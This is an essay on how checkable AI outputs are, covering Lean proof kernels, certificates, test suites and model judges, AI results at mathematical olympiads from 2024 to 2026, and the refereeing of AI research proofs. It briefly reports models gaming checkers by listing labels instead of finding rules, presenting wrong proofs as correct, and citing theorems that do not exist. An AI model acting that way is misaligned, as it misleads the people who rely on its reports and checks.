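# When More Capable AI Systems Produce Less Mechanically Checkable Outputs

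## What it means for an output to be mechanically checkable

An AI system's output is mechanically checkable when a fixed program can decide whether it meets a stated requirement, with no human or AI judgement at the time of the check. A proof in a computer-readable language is mechanically checkable, and so, within limits, is code that comes with tests, but an essay is not. This matters because people increasingly rely on AI work that they often could not have done themselves, and a mechanical check lets them do so without trusting the system that produced it.

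More capable systems have sometimes produced less checkable work. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved mathematical olympiad problems with proofs that a program could check. A year later, the company's stronger system, Deep Think, wrote its proofs in ordinary prose for human graders. But many of the strongest mathematical results of 2026 came with machine-checked proofs. Without exact terms, it is hard to discuss whether capability and checkability really conflict.

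### Output, specification, checker, certificate

Suppose someone asks a system to split 8051 into two smaller factors. The output is what the system returns, here 83 and 97. The specification is the precise statement of the requirements: both numbers exceed 1 and their product is 8051. The checker is the program that accepts or rejects the output, here by performing one multiplication, regardless of how the system found the factors.

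Suppose someone asks an AI system for a review of the literature on sleep and memory. A program can confirm that the cited articles exist and that the quotations appear in them, but not that the review covers the important articles or weighs them fairly, because nobody has specified "important" and "fairly" in terms a program could apply.

Many answers lie between these two. If a program reports that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, two divisions show that 18 divides both numbers, but not that it is the largest number that does. A certificate is extra data, delivered with the answer, that lets a simple checker confirm the answer is correct. Here the integers 4 and −5 are enough, because 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left-hand side, so it must divide 18 and cannot be larger than 18.

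Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, state the general requirement. Let x be the input, y the output and w the certificate. Let φ(x) be the condition that a legitimate input meets, ψ(x, y) the specification, and W(x, y, w) the test that the checker performs. The scheme is sound if

φ(x) ∧ W(x, y, w) → ψ(x, y)

In words, if the input is legitimate and the test succeeds, the output is correct. The algorithm that produced y and w does not appear in the formula, so this guarantee holds even if the algorithm is buggy, secret or a neural network.

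A checker can be much shorter than the program whose output it checks. LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, includes a program that pairs as many points in a network as possible, where each pair must be joined by a link. The algorithm's description and code fill 15 pages, while its checker fits on one. But a short checker can still be wrong. When Alkassar and colleagues tried to prove this one correct, they found that it never confirmed that the proposed pairs were links in the network.

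A checker can err by accepting a bad output (a false positive) or by rejecting a good one (a false negative). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, defines the false positive rate as the share of incorrect outputs that the checker accepts, and the false negative rate as the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Neither rate means much alone, since a program that rejects everything has no false positives. False positives are usually more dangerous for anyone who relies on the output.

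### Lean, Mathlib and the kernel

The strictest checkers in wide use are those for mathematical proofs. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements. Each statement B is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". A program can check such a sequence without understanding the subject. Mathematicians instead write proofs in prose, leaving out whatever a trained reader can supply, and other mathematicians check them by reading.

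Lean is a proof assistant, which combines a language for writing formal proofs with software that checks them. A person or an AI model mostly writes "tactics", short commands such as "simplify this" or "argue by induction", and the software expands these into a fully detailed object called a proof term. A small core program, the kernel, then checks the term. The kernel does nothing else, as the Lean reference manual explains, so a bug in a tactic may block a proof but does not threaten the soundness of the system. A Lean proof is therefore a certificate, which lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare to cryptography, where an untrusted prover gives evidence to a small, trusted verifier.

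Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, Lean's community-reviewed library. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) counts nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in Mathlib's 2.5 million lines. Human review matters more for the definitions than for the proofs, because the kernel can check every step of a proof about prime numbers but can't check whether the definition of "prime" is the usual one.

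Mechanical checking appeals to mathematicians because no researcher can personally verify every result that new work depends on, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). The obstacle used to be the labour of writing formal proofs. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of equal spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026 Anthropic's AI system wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

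### The range of checkers

Below the kernel comes a range of other checkers, which leave progressively more to trust.

| Checker | What the user must trust | What one check costs |
|---|---|---|
| Proof kernel | The logic, the kernel's code, the formal statement | Computing time, from seconds to hours |
| Certificate checker | A short program, and the argument that the certificate suffices | Usually less than finding the answer |
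| Test suite | That the tests cover the cases that matter | Seconds to hours, once someone has written the tests |
| Numerical score | That a higher number means a better result | One run of the scoring program |
| Answer key | The key, and the program that compares answers with it | Almost nothing |
| Laboratory assay | The instruments, and the link between what they measure and what people want | Materials, staff and often days |
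| Model judge | The model, and any rubric (list of weighted criteria) it applies | One or more runs of the model |
| Human expert | Competence, attention and impartiality | Skilled time, often an hour or more |

Model judges and human experts do not meet the definition of a checker, because they exercise judgement during the check. The assay is a borderline case because a program can compare a reading with a threshold, but only after people and instruments have produced the reading.

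Kernel checks need little computation for the assurance they give. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one kernel checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Very large proofs need more computing resources. When Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and Lean expert, tried to compile Anthropic's Fermat proof, the machine ran out of memory. The job succeeded only on a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, he writes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena.

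Kernels can also be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel had skipped a check on one kind of definition. An independent kernel called nanoda also accepted the proof, because of an unrelated bug. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) counted this against independent checkers, and he knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. De Moura drew nearly the opposite lesson, because the false proof needed a different bug in each program, and nanoda's developer had already fixed one of them, so only an outdated copy accepted it. De Moura's argument is stronger on this episode, though Paulson's point about the record stands. Lean now ships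 with four additional kernels. Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them and, under close human supervision, proved it consistent, though users must still trust the compiler and the underlying set theory.

Test suites tend to accept wrong programs, while answer keys tend to reject right answers. Gupta and Joshi report that models' measured success on HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises, fell by up to 28.9% when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold. An answer key can reject a right answer because it is written differently, such as "0.5" instead of "1/2". In mathematics, rule-based comparison with a key almost never accepts a wrong answer, but on average it rejects 7 to 14% of right ones. On general science questions it rejects 42 to 65%. *TinyV* (2025) traces most such rejections to differences in language, formatting and notation.

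The reliability of a model judge depends heavily on how precise its criteria are. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, the criteria are factual (a computed value within a tolerance, a required field). Human raters agreed with one another on 99.8% of verdicts, and the model judge agreed with them on 96.2%. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals instead judged which of several finished pieces of work was better. Each comparison took over an hour on average, the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. The gap between the two studies is only suggestive, because preferences and pass-or-fail verdicts are different things to measure. Still, criteria as precise as those in *MKA* are already close to something an ordinary program could apply.

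When marking criteria are looser, a model judge's marks can differ widely from a human's. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compares the marks of seven models with those of teaching assistants on up to 56 student projects. The average gap ranged from about 14 to 48 points out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's marks had the highest correlation with the assistants' marks, at 0.74, but were about 41 points lower. The models used a slightly different rubric and had no report of how the code ran, which may explain part of the gap. These differences would not explain another of Gupta and Joshi's findings, that some model judges approve a response consisting of a single colon.

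### Valid, faithful, important

Even a flawless kernel establishes only part of what people mean by "the proof has been verified". *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) separates three questions: whether the derivation is valid, whether the formal statement means what people intended, and whether the result matters.

Lean's kernel can check that a proof is valid, provided the user takes some precautions. Lean lets people leave a gap in a proof with the placeholder "sorry" or add their own axioms, so a user should list the axioms a theorem depends on. The Lean manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with possibly malicious ones and recommends a stricter check for them. The user writes the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the proof in isolation, replays it through the kernel, and confirms that it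 proves that exact statement.

Statement fidelity is whether the trusted file contains the right statement. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's Xena post gives two lines of Lean that seem to express this for all natural numbers a, b, c and n. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

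That slip would be noticed quickly, since no proof of a false statement should compile. But if the misstatement is true, and easier to prove than the intended theorem, its proof can compile, and only a reader who knows both the mathematics and the language will notice the error. There may be a lot to read. A recent Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program could ever take over this reading. Even a faithful formal statement does not show that an accompanying prose proof is correct, because an AI translator can change the argument until Lean accepts it, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*.

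People in the field judge whether a result is important. A formal proof that n + 0 = n is valid and faithful, but another one would add nothing useful. The same questions arise outside mathematics. Code may pass tests that miss what the users wanted, and a feature that works as its users wanted may not have been worth building.

### Checkable by machine, readable by people

Mechanical checkability is different from readability. No program can check a prose proof, though people can read it, and a 13-million-line formal proof is checkable but not readable. The factorisation of 8051 is both, which makes the difference easy to forget. Nesterov points out that people have long accepted this difference in software, where a neural network can beat a grandmaster at chess although nobody can extract the chess insight from its matrices.

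Someone who checks a mathematical proof line by line has to understand the objects in it, and so notices whether the theorem makes sense. Machine checking removes the need for that reading, and Kallel and El Louadi argue that it also removes the incidental check on meaning. They take up an older argument by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, who held in 1979 that people come to believe a theorem by reading it, doubting it, simplifying it and using it. Verifications too long for anyone to read never go through that process.

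### Three kinds of shift

When a stronger system's outputs are less checkable than those of a weaker one, one of three quite different things may have happened.

A change of format occurs when a stronger system produces output that is less checkable than its predecessor's on the same kind of task. Between the olympiad proofs of 2024 and 2025, for example, the format changed from formal proofs to prose. Lean still worked in 2025, but its kernel could not take Deep Think's prose as input. Such a change is reversible in principle, since users can ask for the old format or have the new output translated into it.

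When people start using stronger systems for work that never had a checker, the share of checkable output falls, even though no existing task becomes less checkable. For example, a model that once completed short functions under test now also writes literature reviews. Going back to an older format would not help, because somebody would first have to write a specification for the new work.

The third possibility is that the checker still runs, but passing it no longer shows that the output is good. Gupta and Joshi describe a benchmark in which a model must infer a general rule from examples, while the checker tests only the labels that the rule predicts. After training against such checkers, models learned to list the labels one by one without finding any rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Because the task, format and checker stay the same, anyone who looks only at the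 pass rate can miss this change.

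## Mathematical olympiad proofs: from Lean in 2024 to prose in 2025

The clearest change of format happened at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for pre-university students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to work on six problems, each worth up to seven points, for a maximum score of 42. Every problem requires a proof, and "determine" problems also require contestants to first find an answer, such as a number or a set.

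In 2019 researchers launched the IMO Grand Challenge, which called for an AI system that could win a gold medal. The system would receive each problem as a formal statement in Lean and return a proof for Lean's kernel to check. When Google DeepMind announced a gold-medal score in July 2025, members of the challenge's forum doubted that its system qualified. Thaman (2025), in *gdm claims gold medal*, pointed out that the model was proprietary, and another member added that it had not used Lean. Thaman wrote that the assumption that a formal system would win gold first "turned out to be weak".

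### How AlphaProof worked in 2024

That assumption had looked sound a year earlier. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two systems that split the contest problems between them. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry, and AlphaProof wrote proofs for the rest in Lean.

People had written too few formal proofs to train AlphaProof on, so its developers fine-tuned a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. The translations didn't need to be faithful, because even a mistranslated problem is a precise statement that AlphaProof could practise proving or disproving.

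AlphaProof searched for proofs. An unfinished Lean proof has a list of open goals, and each tactic either closes a goal or replaces it with simpler ones. To prove that n(n + 1) is even, for example, one tactic might split the goal into two cases, n even and n odd. The proof is complete when no goals remain. AlphaProof's language model suggested tactics, and an algorithm taken from AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess and Go by playing against itself, guided the search through possible sequences of tactics.

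Lean's kernel checked each proof the search produced. The developers used the accepted proofs to train the language model further, while a plausible argument with a gap received no reward. This training made the model better at suggesting steps for harder problems. The process, a form of reinforcement learning, ran over millions of problems in the weeks before the olympiad.

For the contest, people translated the six problems into Lean by hand. On "determine" problems, AlphaProof generated candidate answers with help from a component that worked in ordinary language, then tried to prove or disprove each one. It kept training during the contest on variations of the problems it had generated, until it found a full solution.

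AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, which pairs a language model with a symbolic deduction engine, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving the formal version. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. One solution took minutes and the others took up to three days, while human contestants had nine hours in total.

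Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, then scored the solutions under the IMO's rules. Software had already checked the reasoning, so people mainly had to judge whether the formal statements and answers matched the contest problems.

### Prose within the time limit

In 2025 Google DeepMind entered an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which read the official problem texts and wrote its proofs in English instead of Lean. The company had already tried a natural-language model on the 2024 problems and liked the results. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, explain that the model explored several lines of reasoning in parallel and combined them before answering. The team trained it on theorem-proving data and gave it a collection of good solutions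 and some general hints on olympiad problems. The model solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit, for 35 points and a gold-medal score.

An experimental OpenAI model solved the same five problems for the same score. According to *openai claims imo gold medal*, which reproduces the announcement by OpenAI's Alexander Wei, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, wrote that about two months earlier the IMO had invited the company to take part in a Lean version of the contest. OpenAI declined because it was working on general reasoning in natural language, "without the constraints of Lean".

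No kernel checked these proofs, so the reliability of the two scores depends on who graded them. IMO coordinators graded Deep Think's proofs by the criteria they used for students, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, reported that graders found most of them easy to follow. The IMO vouched for the solutions but not for the system or how Google ran it. Three former IMO medallists graded each of OpenAI's proofs independently and then agreed on a score. Liu (2026) points out in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that the IMO did not grade OpenAI's proofs.

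Myers had proposed rules for this situation a few weeks before the contest (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). The coordinators who had marked students' work on a problem should also mark the AI's prose, he said, instead of developers marking their own systems. If a system made many attempts, it should choose which to submit, since people who pick the best of 100 attempts are doing part of the work. He thought formal proofs would be easier to mark, as long as the formal statements were right and nobody wanted partial credit. Google's grading followed the rule about coordinators and OpenAI's did not, although OpenAI published its proofs for anyone to check.

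Released models soon produced gold-level proofs in prose too. Huang and Yang, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, obtained them from each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 by prompting the model to check and revise its own drafts.

### Why prose came first

Language models learn from text, and far more mathematics is written in prose than in Lean. When Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof, it said the difference was orders of magnitude and warned that models trained on prose can produce plausible but incorrect steps. Working in prose also removed the need for translation. Luong and Lockhart recall that in 2024 experts had to translate the problems into formal languages and the proofs back into ordinary mathematics.

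A formal proof also has to spell out details that a reader would fill in. *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), by the start-up Axiom, gives examples from the 2025 Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. One problem is to find which patterns of rises and falls the largest number of permutations share. Axiom's mathematicians and AxiomProver, the company's system for writing Lean proofs, had the same idea, which was to find the largest or smallest element, cut the sequence there, and treat the two pieces separately. The argument takes a couple of paragraphs in English, but the Lean version is 2,054 lines long and took 518 minutes to generate.

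The best evidence that Lean was more of an obstacle than the mathematics comes from a later experiment. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) had Lean experts write formal statements for 60 olympiad-style problems, half labelled Basic and half Advanced. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given 128 attempts at each problem, proved 20% of the Basic problems and 3.3% of the Advanced ones. Its success rates were the same when it was given a correct prose proof and asked only to translate it into Lean. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored 55.2% and 17.6% when human experts graded its prose proofs.

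Gaps in the formal library mattered less at this level because olympiad problems need only elementary mathematics, most of which Mathlib covers. Geometry was the main exception, and both Google DeepMind and the Chinese company ByteDance built separate engines for it. Combinatorics may not have been another exception, because it remained difficult in prose. Both of AlphaProof's failures were in that field, but so was the one problem that neither Deep Think nor OpenAI's model solved in 2025.

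### The Open Proof Corpus

For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 judges who had all either competed in the IMO or reached the last stages of national selection. Over four weeks, the judges marked 5,062 prose proofs as correct or incorrect. Six language models had written the proofs for 1,010 contest problems.

Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

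(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

This gives an error rate of about 5%. The true rate may be higher, because most disagreements arose when one judge missed a mistake, and if a mistake is subtle enough for one judge to miss, the other is more likely to miss it too.

To compare prose proofs with formal ones, the researchers took 114 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems in formal languages. When a problem asked for an answer, they gave that answer to the prose models, because the formal versions also include it. Gemini 2.5 Pro proved almost 83% of these problems. Goedel-Prover-V2, the best open model for writing Lean proofs, had solved less than 19% of PutnamBench.

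The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first covers a subset of the benchmark and the second covers all of it, and because people graded the prose proofs while Lean's kernel checked the formal ones. Putnam problems and their solutions are also public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. These problems could not plausibly explain a difference of 64 percentage points, and Dekoninck and colleagues make the same argument about the training data. A more serious problem is that the comparison is between a large commercial model and a much smaller specialist. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, a private system that searches for proofs over many steps, had already reached 50% in Lean. Dekoninck and colleagues caution against comparing that number with their own, because their prose models had no such search procedure. Still, it suggests that a good part of the gap came from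 how much effort had gone into each system.

Users who accepted prose also gave up mechanical detection of wrong proofs. In the corpus's more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, the models admitted only 114 times that they could not solve the problem, and all but five of those admissions came from OpenAI's o3. In the other solutions, the models presented wrong proofs as right. Checking the final answer against a key would not have caught them all. On a set of problems with numerical or similar answers, o3's accuracy dropped by almost 30% once the judges also required a valid proof, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's dropped by 8%.

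Model judges offered a partial substitute for Lean's kernel. GPT-5's majority verdict over five runs matched the human verdict on 90.8% of the proofs in a test set, about as often as two human judges agreed with each other. But three of the four models tested on their own proofs judged them less accurately than they judged other models' proofs.

### A lasting shift away from symbols?

Some researchers drew conclusions about formal methods in general from the 2025 medals. The Decoder's *AI Math Olympiad wins revive the debate over symbols* reports that Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind called the results part of a "long-term shift" that brings AI closer to human intelligence. Lampinen disagrees with the tradition that treats exact manipulation of symbols as the real reasoning and a neural network as an aid to it, a description that fits AlphaProof fairly well. He argues that formal systems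 such as Lean are instead tools people learn to use, that symbols acquire meaning through use and agreement, and that mathematics advances through the ideas behind the manipulations.

This has held up well as an account of how the strongest systems reason. It does not imply that their outputs will stay in prose, and the 2025 olympiad offered evidence against that, since two companies obtained medal-level results with formal proofs.

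| Contest | System | Output | Result | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Formal | 28 of 42 | Software, then Gowers and Myers |
| IMO 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | Prose | 35 of 42 | IMO coordinators |
| IMO 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | Prose | 35 of 42 | Three former medallists |
| IMO 2025 | Seed-Prover | Formal | 30 of 42 | Software, with a score certified by the IMO |
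| IMO 2025 | Aristotle | Formal | 5 of 6 problems | Lean |
| Putnam 2025 | AxiomProver | Formal | 12 of 12 problems | Lean |

ByteDance Seed (2025) reported that Seed-Prover earned 30 points, a silver-medal score, in three days. It solved four problems fully and received two points for a fifth, partial credit that a kernel cannot award. A longer search after the deadline completed the fifth proof. Aristotle, from the start-up Harmonic, produced Lean proofs for five problems. Harmonic's *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* stresses that these proofs needed no human checking because Lean had verified them.

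That is true of the reasoning, but not of the problem statements. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* notes that somebody had to rewrite the questions for these systems, which can make a problem easier. One of the 2025 Putnam problems asks for the largest a and the smallest b such that a·x(π − x) ≤ sin x ≤ b·x(π − x) for all x between 0 and π. If the Lean file already states that a = 1/π and b = 4/π², the system only has to prove it. If the file leaves the answer open, a system might answer "the largest number with this property", which is correct but useless, and a person has to decide whether to accept it.

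All five non-geometry problems at the 2025 olympiad asked contestants to "determine" an answer. After Harmonic presented its results, Myers asked in a Zulip Chat Archive thread (2025) whether Aristotle had worked in "easy mode, with the answer included", as the company's video seemed to show. He also asked why Harmonic had prepared its own Lean statements. Myers (2025) had published a set in *IMO 2025 problem statements* before any of these results came out, and had argued that companies would deserve criticism for making their scores hard to compare if they did not agree on a common version. A formal score at an olympiad therefore also depends on human decisions, but on far fewer than a prose score does, and anyone can inspect them by reading a short file.

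### Formal provers since the 2025 olympiad

The formal systems improved quickly. In December 2025, ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025) reported Lean proofs of the first five problems of the 2025 IMO, which would have earned 35 points. The proofs took 16.5 hours, less than twice the time that students get, though the problems had by then been public for five months.

AxiomProver's result at the Putnam competition that month is stronger evidence, because the problems were new. An official proctor handed them to Axiom's staff as each session began. AxiomProver had solved eight of the 12 in Lean by the end of the exam, and Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that it solved the other four over the following days. The best human score was 110 out of 120 and the median was 2. AxiomProver solved one problem that nearly all of Axiom's own mathematicians had failed to solve, and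 another that was geometric, although it had no geometry engine.

These are specialised systems, but general language models have since reached the same level with Lean as a tool. On the Putnam problems, Kung and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own wrote no valid Lean proof in 128 attempts at each. Inside their LEAP framework, the same model solved all 12. The difference lies in how the work proceeds:

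1. The model writes an informal argument for the goal, translates it into Lean, and revises it using the compiler's error messages.
2. If that fails, it drafts a plan in prose that reduces the goal to several lemmas (intermediate results).
3. It turns the plan into a Lean sketch that proves the goal on the assumption that the lemmas hold. The placeholder "sorry" may stand in for the proofs of the lemmas but nowhere else, and Lean checks the sketch.
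4. A model judge decides whether the lemmas are really easier than the original goal. If they are not, the system tries another plan.
5. Each lemma becomes a new goal. The system stores every lemma it proves, so that other branches can use it.

The model judge only steers the search, so a bad decision wastes time but cannot make Lean accept a false proof. The model reasons in prose and writes its final proof in Lean, so prose and formal proof are no longer alternatives here. This is close to Lampinen's picture of symbols as tools, but the output is fully checkable. Luong and Lockhart, who led Google's prose entry in 2025, also co-wrote LEAP.

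AI systems still fail to solve many of the hardest olympiad problems. On the 60 problems that Kung and colleagues formalised, LEAP solved 83.3% of the Basic set and 56.7% of the Advanced set. Aristotle solved 48% of all 60, and specialised provers without such a framework solved about 5%. Aristotle also solved nine of the 12 Putnam problems in two attempts.

The 2026 olympiad brought the first perfect AI scores. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports 42 points for dots-note-3.0, a language model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, and ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) reports a perfect score for Huawei too. RedNote submitted its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на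 найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants had a perfect score. The investor Deedy Das also gave the problems to four other systems, including one from Axiom, and reported full marks for all of them. The contest can no longer distinguish between the best systems, whatever format they write in.

In 2024, AlphaProof needed experts to translate problems into Lean, which was one of the original reasons for preferring prose. That reason has also weakened, because AxiomProver now accepts a problem in ordinary language and writes the Lean statement itself before proving it, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). But this means the system being tested writes its own specification, so somebody still has to check that the Lean statement matches the problem they posed.

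## Research-level proofs in prose and the cost of checking them

Olympiad graders start with a known solution and a marking scheme. Someone who checks a proposed proof of an open problem has neither, and few other people may know the field well enough to help. Two projects recorded how much work it takes to check prose proofs by language models: Google DeepMind's attempt on 700 open problems in late 2025, and First Proof, a series of tests that mathematicians ran in 2026.

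### Aletheia and 700 Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind many conjectures, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In December 2025, Google DeepMind gave the 700 then listed there as open to Aletheia, a research agent that runs on Gemini Deep Think. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, emphasizing the failures as much as the successes.

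Aletheia includes a verifier, a model judge that reads the prose proofs and filters out bad ones. It passed 212 responses as potentially correct. Mathematicians who mostly did not specialise in the relevant fields went through these quickly and left 27 candidates for a smaller group of specialists. Twelve of the 212 were too ambiguous to grade, for example because the question itself was open-ended. The other 200 came out like this:

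| Verdict | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

People therefore had to check about 16 responses for each one that answered the question. The verifier may still have been useful. If Aletheia's attempts on the other 488 problems were all wrong, the verifier accepted 137 of 625 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 22%. That rate might be tolerable if most of the answers were right, but only 63 of the 700 were known to be even technically correct, so the accepted wrong answers outnumbered the right ones by more than two to one.

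The 13 good responses were also less impressive than they first looked. In five cases Aletheia had found a published solution that the website had missed, and in three it had rediscovered a known one. The remaining five seemed to be new, though three solved only part of a problem. The specialists thought none of the five would make a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of graduate exercises.

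### The case against Lean, and what took longest

Feng and colleagues gave two reasons for not relying on formal proofs. First, only a tiny part of the research literature exists in Lean, so a system that must write Lean cannot draw on most known theorems. This matters much more in research than at an olympiad. Second, many statements in the database are flawed if read literally, so an expert would still have to work out whether a formal proof settled the problem Erdős intended.

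The second reason applies to the 50 responses that solved the wrong problem but not to the 137 flawed ones, which a kernel would have rejected without anyone having to read them. An expert also needs to check the formal statement only once per problem, regardless of how many answers are submitted. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom later chose 68 open Erdős problems and accepted only Lean proofs.

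Feng and colleagues spent less effort checking the mathematics than finding out whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. Many misreadings came from terminology. Nobody had given Aletheia the conventions stated on Bloom's site, so it confused, for example, two operations that share the name convolution. Other problems were too easy because somebody had left out a condition when copying them. The site had copied Erdős-75 accurately, but Erdős's own wording was wrong. Aletheia solved the problem as written, which was not trivial, and only outside experts noticed that Erdős had meant to pose a different one.

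It was just as hard to establish which solutions were new. The count of new solutions fell from nine to five as the team found earlier work, without anyone finding a mathematical error. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had answered Erdős-1089, apparently without its authors noticing. Erdős-397 was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. The team searched Aletheia's reasoning logs to make sure it had not copied the published solutions it rediscovered, but could not rule out that the model had absorbed them in training. They call this risk "subconscious plagiarism" and point out that formal verification can't detect it.

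These proportions probably depend on the problems. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems Aletheia solved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. Short solutions to obscure problems are relatively easy to check for correctness, but it is hard to tell whether they are already in the literature. Longer proofs of harder statements may take more work to check for correctness.

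### First Proof

First Proof is a better measure of how much work it takes to check a proof, because it largely removes the other two difficulties. Its problems come from mathematicians who have recently solved them but not yet published the solutions, so each contributor knows what the question means. The organisers also try to exclude problems whose solutions follow easily from the existing literature.

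The first batch, in February 2026, was informal. The organisers published ten problems for anyone to try, released the solutions a week later and did not grade the submissions. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organisers found some of the AI solutions nearly impossible to vet. It was also hard to tell how much people had helped the AI systems. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes OpenAI's admission that its staff had sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful, although the rules forbade such help.

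The organisers ran the systems themselves for the second batch, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch*. Each of the ten problems had a human proof of at most eight pages. The organisers tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from academic teams. These harnesses are programs that call a model many times and have it criticise its own drafts. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. The systems produced 39 solutions, one fewer than planned, because of a technical failure.

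In June, 30 specialists met at Harvard to referee the solutions, which were labeled with animal names instead of the systems' names. Two or three referees read each solution. If they found a mathematical error, they had to call the revisions minor if they would trust a competent colleague to fix it without checking the correction themselves, and major otherwise. A proof that was correct and comprehensible but ugly had to receive at least "minor revisions".

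| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, meaning they fell in the first two columns, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil's solution to a problem about a randomly perturbed heat equation impressed the referees with a new approach and proved a stronger intermediate result than the human proof did. Momus's developers reported faults that had corrupted its run.

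The costs in the table do not include refereeing. Thirty referees worked for two days, which is about a day and a half of expert time per solution, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced each of its solutions for about $12.

### Detail in the wrong places

The referees' reports explain some of the effort of checking. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the AI solutions tended to treat routine steps meticulously and gloss over the most difficult ones. One solution included a justification that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. In some solutions, a key claim is said to follow from "standard arguments", and in others the papers cited for it do not contain it.

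On the problem about the heat equation, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere (outside a negligible set of points). The whole difficulty of the problem lay in that difference, and the referees thought a non-expert would have trouble finding the mistake. On another problem, the same system deduced the answer in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but the paper contains no such theorem.

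A gap in a proof can take referees a long time to assess even when the missing claim is true. ProofCouncil's solution to a problem on matroids, which are abstract models of linear independence, relied on a fact that it wrongly described as known. The referees thought the fact was probably true, but they spent a long time considering how to prove it and debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. Lean would not have accepted the solution as complete without a proof of that fact.

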